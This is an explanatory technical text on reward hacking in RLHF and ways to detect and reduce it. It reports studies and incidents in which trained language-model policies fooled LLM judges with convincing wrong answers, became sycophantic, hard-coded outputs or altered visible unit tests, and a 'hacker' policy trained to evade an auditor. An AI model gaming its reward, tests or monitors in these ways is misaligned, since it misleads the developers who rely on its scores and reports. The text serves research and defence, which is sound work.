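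A newer experiment gave the judge the full problem and included a control trained on the true reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A frozen language model was given each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. Its preference for "Yes" over "No" set the reward. At regular intervals, a program checked the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems against an answer key. The table shows some of the results after 150 steps.

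| Source of the reward | Policy | Held-out answers the judge accepts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

In one accepted answer, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer 0.82 out of 1. Training can produce such answers by reinforcing whatever the judge accepts. The policy does not have to be reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what its grader rewards.

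The answer-key runs show how much of the result is due to the judge. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the method could improve that model when the reward was correct. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve under a judge is only weak evidence against the judge. But its fall from 33% to 2% is stronger evidence, because its accuracy hardly changed with the answer key.

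Larger judges were less likely to accept wrong answers than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict this well across families. Late in training, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

### Measuring the gap

The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts is a more direct measure of this kind of hacking than its overall acceptance rate. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

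$$\text{acceptance rate}-a=(1-a)f-a(1-t)$$

When wrong answers become more convincing, $f$ rises and the gap widens, even if accuracy stays the same. The gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, so developers should look for it on tasks the policy often fails.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this gap with a Qwen3 model that judged its own answers to the same kind of mathematics problems. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to an average of 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one of those runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. A control that rewarded matches with the answer key did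 not inflate the judge's acceptance rate.

A second model is a weak check for reward hacking. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which had no part in Zhou's training, also accepted more wrong answers after the training than before it. Even requiring all three judges to agree let through 55% of the wrong answers. Similarly, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write adversarial answers that scored well with the gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard. A fixed check, or a person with enough time, is a better independent measure.

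Zhou's results also show that response length is not a reliable sign of reward hacking. The Qwen policy's convincing wrong answers were shorter on average than its earlier answers. With a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed hacking, and in those runs the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The other two runs showed no hacking under the same settings, so a single run without hacking doesn't establish that a training method is safe.

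### Falling variety and set phrases

A policy that is losing variety can look as though it is learning. In Wang's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's rollout accuracy rose from 51% to 74% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But rollouts are random samples. If training raises the policy's chance of answering a problem correctly from 60% to 95%, rollout accuracy rises even though the policy's most likely answer was already correct.

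Wang also scored greedy answers, which always take the most probable next token. After 50 steps, sampled answers had become 23 points more accurate, while greedy answers had gained only 3.5 points, a rise that could be chance. Variety fell in the same way when the answer key supplied the reward. Falling variety therefore shows that a policy is becoming more consistent, not that it is hacking.

Set phrases can reveal more, because their wording sometimes points to the evaluator. When Wang used a Llama model as the judge, the Qwen policies stopped marking their final answers with "####" and began writing "The answer is:", a common Llama style. To find such changes, a developer can count words and short phrases in recent rollouts and in the reference model's answers to the same prompts, then read examples of those whose use has grown most. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*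 (2025) introduces an automatic monitor that can prompt developers to stop a run early.

### The GPT-4o update

Some faults reach users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

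An invented example shows how a second reward can do this without any change to the first. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2(1-w)-0.4w=0.2-0.6w$$

The flattering answer wins once $w$ passes one third.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, these tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so a good result partly reflected that training had raised the ratings it optimised for. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the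 update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

Replacing the update with an earlier version is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report repeating the training without the ratings and with everything else the same, which it would need to do to isolate their effect. It also doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or a measured rate of sycophancy before and after the update. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

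### The goblins

A second OpenAI case began with a harmless verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to Nerdy, a user-selectable personality instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

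The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

Training had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words became more common without those instructions by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. Reusing outputs could then reinforce the habit, because rewarding answers that contain creature words leads the policy to use them in more rollouts, and some of those rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found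 many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4 did.

This account gives stronger evidence of cause than the GPT-4o account because it identifies a particular reward and measures which way that reward pushed. The evidence for transfer is less direct. Transfer would produce a parallel rise in both settings, but so could another reward or dataset that favoured creature words everywhere.

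OpenAI's remedies don't isolate the cause of the creature mentions. It removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it reports no separate result for either change. These mentions fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but retiring it also removed the instructions that asked for playful language. Separate training runs, one with only the reward removed and one with only the data filtered, would show how much each contributed.

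### Comparing outputs with and without a feature

OpenAI's audit is simple enough for any developer who has saved rollouts and their scores. First, choose a feature, such as a word that has become more common. For each prompt $x$ with answers of both kinds, take the average score $\bar r_1(x)$ of the answers that have the feature and the average score $\bar r_0(x)$ of those that don't. Over $N$ such prompts, the uplift is

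$$\frac1N\sum_x\big(\bar r_1(x)-\bar r_0(x)\big)$$

If training combines several rewards, a separate calculation for each one shows which of them favours the feature.

The comparison has to be made within each prompt because some prompts tend to produce both the feature and high scores. Suppose a serious prompt's answers average 0.3 without a creature word and 0.4 with one, and a playful prompt's average 0.7 and 0.8. The uplift is 0.1 for each prompt. If creature words appear in 10% of the serious prompt's answers and 60% of the playful prompt's, pooling equal numbers of answers from each gives averages of 0.42 without the word and 0.74 with it. The apparent uplift is 0.32, more than three times the uplift within either prompt.

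A small increase in score can make a habit much more common. If a word adds 0.1 to the score of any answer and $\beta=0.05$, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that the odds of using the word rise by a factor of $e^{2}\approx7.4$. A word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in about one in 136.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited or how large the uplifts were. There must have been at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number can give the figure of 76.2%. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would show an uplift about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, datasets from one training programme may well not be independent.

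An uplift also doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To test the word's effect, a developer can replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again, much as researchers use matched pairs to test reward models before training. If the score falls, the reward model is responding to the word. The developer still has to judge whether it should, since most uses of "frog" in OpenAI's search were legitimate.

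### Reconstructing the reward

OpenAI could score outputs with each of its own rewards, but outsiders usually can't. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to work out what training rewarded by comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the original. A scoring network $R$ then learns to pick out the trained model's answer $y^+$ from the others, $y_1^-,\dots,y_4^-$, by minimising

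$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

If the network scores the trained model's answer 2 and the others 0, it assigns the right choice a probability of 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. The loss is lowest when $R$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, that logarithm represents the reward divided by $\beta$, up to another constant for the prompt.

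A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity with a small number of active features, then breaks the reconstructed score into a sum of contributions from individual features. The researchers flag the features that raise the scores of known hacked answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual. In a test on overlong answers, the flagged features included restatements, needless caveats and padded lists. In a test on excessive caution, they included standard refusals and hedging phrases.

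Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores was 0.81 to 0.89. In three tests of detection, the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86% to 91% of the time. The original proxy reward did so 68% to 72% of the time, and simple rules written for each kind of hacking did so 58% to 79% of the time.

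The method works only after training, when the developer has already paid for the run. It also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the specific hacking behaviour, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at finding a new one. A reward model's mistakes can't show up until the policy exploits them.

The reconstruction isn't unique either, because different rewards can produce the same policy. When training combines several rewards with supervised fine-tuning, the difference between the two models reflects all of them. In the goblin case, the method might have shown that training had made creature words more valuable, but not that the Nerdy reward was responsible. OpenAI identified that reward as the cause by scoring the outputs with it directly.

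## Making the reward model harder to exploit

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes, but it leaves the mistakes in place. Retraining on counterexamples removes only biases that someone has already identified. Developers can also make the reward signal more robust without asking people to label the policy's new outputs. They usually start by using more than one reward model.

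### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, an answer that one model overrates will usually get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

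The third rule penalises disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score an answer 4, 4 and 1. The mean is 3, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 2, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalised score is 2. A second answer gets 2.5 from all three models, so it scores 2.5 under every rule. Training on the mean favours the first answer, while the other two rules favour the second. Favouring the second helps if two models have overrated the first answer, but it passes over a good answer if the third model has underrated it.

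Taking the minimum makes sense only if the models score on the same scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee. If the third model scores every answer to this prompt three points lower than the others do, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

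Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, for their main results, ensembles of five 44-million-parameter proxies. The proxies learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement between people. Optimising against the minimum or the penalised score did not cause overoptimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, but optimising against the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

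PPO was harder to control. Training on the minimum or the penalised score reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised score. Training on the mean apparently led the policy to answers that only some of the models overrated.

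### Why reward models share mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. These had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two reward models with different pretraining usually chose a different best answer from the same 16. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that one of them had overrated.

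As expected, an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models caught more mistakes. In best-of-n summarization at the largest model size, the summaries it chose beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so all three figures are probably too high. Judging the PPO runs with a general language model instead revealed more reward hacking.

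Even with separate pretraining, all five models made some of the same mistakes. On an assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. On one summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. On another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can disagree about borderline answers and still extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data. If all three models in the earlier example had scored a bad answer 4, the mean, the minimum and the penalised score would all have been 4.

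A larger ensemble doesn't solve this. Suppose each model's error has a shared part $b$ and an independent part with standard deviation $s$. The typical error of the mean of $k$ models is then

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}}$$

With $b=1$ and $s=2$, it is 2.24 for one model, 1.34 for five and 1.08 for 25, and it never falls below 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result for the best policy under a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the reward models' average score, which includes any bias they share. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, whereas people's errors are often biased in the same direction. This may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

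### Averaging the parameters

Five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up about 70 GB at two bytes per parameter, and all five have to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less memory because their members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added parameters called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the adapters protected better against reward hacking.

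Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduced the cost of scoring to that of a single model by averaging the parameters of $M$ reward models instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m$$

Averaging the parameters of these reward models works because they all come from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Unrelated networks can do the same job with very different parameters, so averaging them would normally produce nonsense. In experiments, a mixture of two such reward models had an accuracy at least as high as the average of their separate accuracies. The training runs differed in data order, learning rate, dropout rate and the fine-tuning checkpoint they started from.

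Parameter averaging also helps with wrong labels. Each run memorises them differently, and averaging the parameters weakens whatever the runs don't share. Averaging the scores did not have this benefit in the WARM paper's tests. On a summarisation task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, by an automatic measure of preference. The WARM policy's quality still fell eventually, but averaging more models delayed the fall.

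Averaging keeps what the runs have in common, including their shared mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that neither WARM nor two other robust reward-modelling methods stopped PPO from amplifying a bias that tended to appear in the better answers.

### Reshaping the score

A developer with only one reward model can still change how its scores affect training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes comparing each answer's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt, and passing the differences through the logistic function:

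$$R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is the average probability that the answer would beat a reference answer. Suppose the only reference answer has a score of 2. Raising the policy's score from 2 to 4 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 8 to 12 adds only about 0.002, so a moderate KL penalty can easily outweigh the gain from pursuing extreme scores.

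Reshaping the reward with a single reference answer doesn't change how answers are ranked, so an overrated answer still comes first. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also undo the protection that reshaping provides. If half the answers in a group have raw scores of 8 and half have 12, their reshaped rewards are almost equal, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

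Other methods change what the score depends on. As *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) explains, ODIN trains a reward model with two final layers, one of which learns the preference for length, and discards that layer before scoring. This requires someone to identify the bias in advance. InfoRM avoids that requirement by limiting how much information about an answer can reach the score, so that irrelevant details are more likely to drop out.

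### Training a second model to find overrated answers

Adversarial methods look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy exploits them. Adv-RM, for example, searches for answers on which reward models disagree and retrains the reward model on them. Because it relies on disagreement, it can't find an answer that every model overrates.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy, the hacker, to search for ways to exploit a frozen reward model. PPO trains the hacker to get high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection by a small network, the auditor. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good.

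Some of the hacker's high-scoring answers really are good, so the auditor needs a way to choose examples of cheating. Each prompt in the preference data has a preferred and a rejected answer. The method gives the hacker's answer a suspicion score

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ is close to 1 if, in the reward model's internal activity, the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, then $G=2$. With $C=0.9$, the suspicion score is 0.2, and the hacker's answer is probably just better. With $C=0.2$, the score is 1.6, and the answer becomes an example of cheating.

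The real policy then trains with the auditor frozen and the reward multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. The auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 on 500 good answers and 0.21 on 500 exploits with similarly high scores. With $\gamma=2$, an answer keeps 79% of its reward at an estimate of 0.89 and 4% at 0.21.

The researchers trained three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer, gaming is how often it cheats on visible unit tests, and solved is how many programming problems it solves according to hidden tests.

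| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Stronger KL control | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
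| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking the most and kept nearly all the helpfulness that PPO had added. The other two policies showed the same pattern. The method in the row above the auditor's used the same hacker's answers to retrain the reward model, so most of the difference between those rows should come from the auditor. But even with the auditor, the policy still cheated on tests nearly five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

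The auditor's accuracy is harder to judge because the paper reports two sets of figures that can't describe the same answers. Among high-scoring answers, the auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of the good ones and 4% to 9% of the exploits. Error rates that low would imply at least an 85% chance that it rates a random good answer above a random exploit, but the paper puts that chance at 79% to 84%.

The auditor also worked less well on kinds of hacking it was not trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy was useful against long answers, and vice versa, but transfer to or from test-gaming was close to chance. The hacking itself generalized more easily. Training the hacker only to game tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

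Multiplying by $A^\gamma$ also requires positive scores. With an $A^\gamma$ of 0.04, a bad answer's score would rise from −2 to −0.08. Developers therefore have to shift or rescale a Bradley-Terry model's scores first. The auditor is a learned evaluator too, and the policy might learn to exploit it over a long enough run. Beigi and colleagues expect a frozen auditor to resist exploitation because it learned from a hacker trained to evade it.

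### Editing the scoring layer

A developer who already has examples of a reward model's mistake may be able to remove it without any training. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing a scalar reward model's final layer. The paper also introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of hacking, such as citing fake authority, leaving out a step of reasoning, removing caveats and answering a slightly different question.

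Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single fault and nearly the same length, and law students checked the results. The other 419 came from an existing benchmark. Eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. Results on some patterns were much worse than these averages. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the legal answer with its caveats intact only 21% of the time.

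A scalar reward model computes its score as $r=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers describing the answer and $w$ is a list of weights. For each target pattern, HARVE takes the pairs that the reward model gets wrong and averages the difference in $h$ between the hacked and good answers. It then removes the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w$$

Here $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the hacking directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

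For example, suppose $h$ contains two numbers, for substance and confidence, and $w=(2,1)$. A good answer with $h=(3,1)$ scores 7, and a hacked answer with $h=(2,4)$ scores 8. With $\alpha=1$, the weights become (2.1, 0.7) and both answers score 7. With $\alpha=1.5$, they become (2.15, 0.55), so the good answer still scores 7 but the hacked answer scores 6.5. When $\alpha$ is 1, moving in the average hacking direction doesn't change the score, and when $\alpha$ is larger, it lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight models, so every edit penalised movement in that direction.

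For each reward model, the experiment targeted the three or four legal and compliance patterns on which the model did worst. The table gives simple averages of the eight models' results. Fine-tuning used the same RewardHackBench training pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary comparisons.

| Share of pairs where the good answer wins | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target patterns | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
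| Other patterns | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The gain on target patterns is 24 points in these averages, although the paper's text gives 21.1. On other patterns, three of the eight models got slightly worse. One model accounts for about half the total gain on RM-Bench, and the researchers used RM-Bench results when choosing $\alpha$, so RM-Bench isn't a fully independent test. Some losses were large. The 3-billion-parameter model that was biased against caveats doubled its score on RM-Bench's chat questions, but its mathematics score fell from 36% to 29%.

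All of these results come from scoring fixed answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with an edited reward model. A policy trained that way could learn to exploit errors outside the directions that HARVE removed, or to produce answers that benefit from the new penalty.

### Anchoring the reward with fixed checks

Part of a task often has a verifiable answer even when the whole doesn't. A program can pass or fail its tests, for example, while its readability remains a matter of judgement. Let $v$ be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and let $r$ be a learned readability score between 0 and 1. Two simple ways to combine them are

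$$R_{\text{sum}}=v+wr\qquad\qquad R_{\text{gated}}=v\,(1+wr)$$

With $w=0.5$, a working program with a readability of 0.2 gets 1.1 from either formula. A broken program with a readability of 1 gets 0.5 from the sum and 0 from the gated version. With the sum, no broken program can outscore a working one if $w$ is below 1. No positive weight would guarantee this if $r$ had no upper limit, so it makes sense to bound the learned score before adding it.

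On hard problems, every program in a group may fail. With the summed reward, the learned score alone then determines which programs training reinforces, so the policy learns to write code that is more readable but still fails. The gated reward gives every failure 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group, which is usually better.

When every program passes, the learned score alone determines which gets more reward under either formula, so the policy can still exploit it, for example by adding needless comments. The check protects only the part of the task it covers, and only if the policy can't tamper with it. In Beigi and colleagues' coding task, the policy could see the tests, and ordinary PPO raised the rate of hard-coding outputs or altering tests from about 4% to between 55% and 61%. A learned reward model supplied the reward in those runs, so they don't measure the benefit of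 combining a learned score with a fixed check. But the same tricks would defeat a fixed check that used the visible tests, so the policy shouldn't be able to see or edit the tests that set the reward.

### Costs and kinds of evidence

| Method | Work before policy training | Work per scored answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five reward-model runs | Five passes | Policy training and best-of-n |
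| Ensemble with separate pretraining | Five pretraining runs as well | Five passes | Policy training and best-of-n |
| WARM with six models | Six reward-model runs | One pass | Policy training and best-of-n |
| Auditor | Training a hacker and a small network | One pass and the small network | Policy training |
| HARVE | Collecting matched pairs | One pass | Fixed answers only |

WARM often takes the least extra work to try first, because a developer who has tried several learning rates already has models to average. Training and testing the auditor took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, so the auditor makes more sense when hacking persists, provided the developer controls the reward model's internals. HARVE takes little computation, but writing good matched pairs takes expert time. Before relying on an edited reward model, a developer should briefly train one policy with the original and another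 with the edited version, then have people compare their answers at the same KL divergence.

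## Retraining the evaluator on the policy's new outputs

Ensembles, auditors and edited scoring layers all rely on preference data the developer already has, which usually covers the policy's outputs from before reinforcement learning. A more direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model with them.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

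Suppose the initial policy writes short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time. People prefer the longer of two short answers, because it tells them more, and the shorter of two long ones, because the rest is padding. Suppose also that the reward model is so simple that it can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If answers are paired at random, 81% of pairs contain two short answers, 1% contain two long ones, and 18% contain one of each. If the mixed pairs favour neither rule, the model learns that longer is better, which is right for about 99% of the other pairs. The policy then learns to write long answers. Once 90% of its answers are long, the rule is wrong for about 99% of the new pairs that aren't mixed.

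A million more comparisons from the initial policy would not change the rule. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the argument general. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the reward model parameters with the lowest possible loss on the old policy's answers, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ those with the lowest loss on the current policy's answers. By definition,

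$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

and unlimited data from the old policy only brings the reward model closer to $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The two sides would be equal if the network could represent people's preferences exactly, but no real reward model can. Even a network flexible enough to learn both rules about length would have only 100 pairs from which to learn the one that now matters.

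### The loop and its predicted gain

Iterated RLHF repeats the usual procedure in rounds. In each round, people compare answers from the current policy. The developer then retrains the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones, and trains the policy against the new reward model.

The overoptimisation law from 2022 predicts how much this should help. For reinforcement learning, the law puts the true reward at $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Each round then contributes the law's value at $d/k$, and the total is

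$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

The predicted gain from retraining over $k$ rounds is therefore $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=4$, a single run ends with a true reward of 1.23, slightly below its earlier peak of 1.36. Two rounds reach 2.61 and four reach 4.00.

The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as useful to an improved policy as the first one was to the initial policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of length 1 take the policy to $d=4$. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so retraining recovers none of the losses included in $\alpha$, such as those from random noise in the scores.

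The prediction also fails when the rounds become very short. By the formula, a hundred rounds would reach 10.4, and the total would keep growing without limit as rounds were added. That growth comes from the infinite slope at the starting point, where the formula can't be right. The formula supports a few rounds of retraining, but it can't be used to work out how many are worth doing.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

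Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the retraining loop with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every setting used eight random seeds, and one used four.

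The study tested three ways of training the evaluator on the comparisons: using only the latest round, every round so far, or a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data. In these tests, the policy restarted from the initial model each time. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy had a negative gold score, but by the fourth round all three methods kept the score positive. Keeping all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

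These results help separate the benefit of using answers from newer policies from the benefit of having more data. A reward model trained only on the latest round has no more than one round's worth of comparisons, so its improvement over the first round must come from which policy produced the answers. Adding old comparisons while holding the total fixed helped only slightly. Most of the advantage of keeping all the comparisons therefore seems to come from having up to four times as much data, and only a little from the variety of policies that produced the answers.

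Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every setting. Average scores showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the average or minimum score did nearly as well by the fourth round as combining all the data, but it required every past model to score every answer.

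A gold model's labels are equally reliable in every round, but human labels may become less reliable as the policy improves, because its mistakes are often harder to notice. The gains from human labels could therefore shrink sooner.

### Where to restart the policy

Each round can start from the initial policy, from the latest one, or from a mixture. Wolf and colleagues made the mixture by interpolating the parameters:

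$$\text{next start}=(1-\eta)\times\text{previous start}+\eta\times\text{previous result}$$

With $\eta=1$, training continues from the latest policy. With $\eta=0.5$, it starts halfway between the previous round's start and end.

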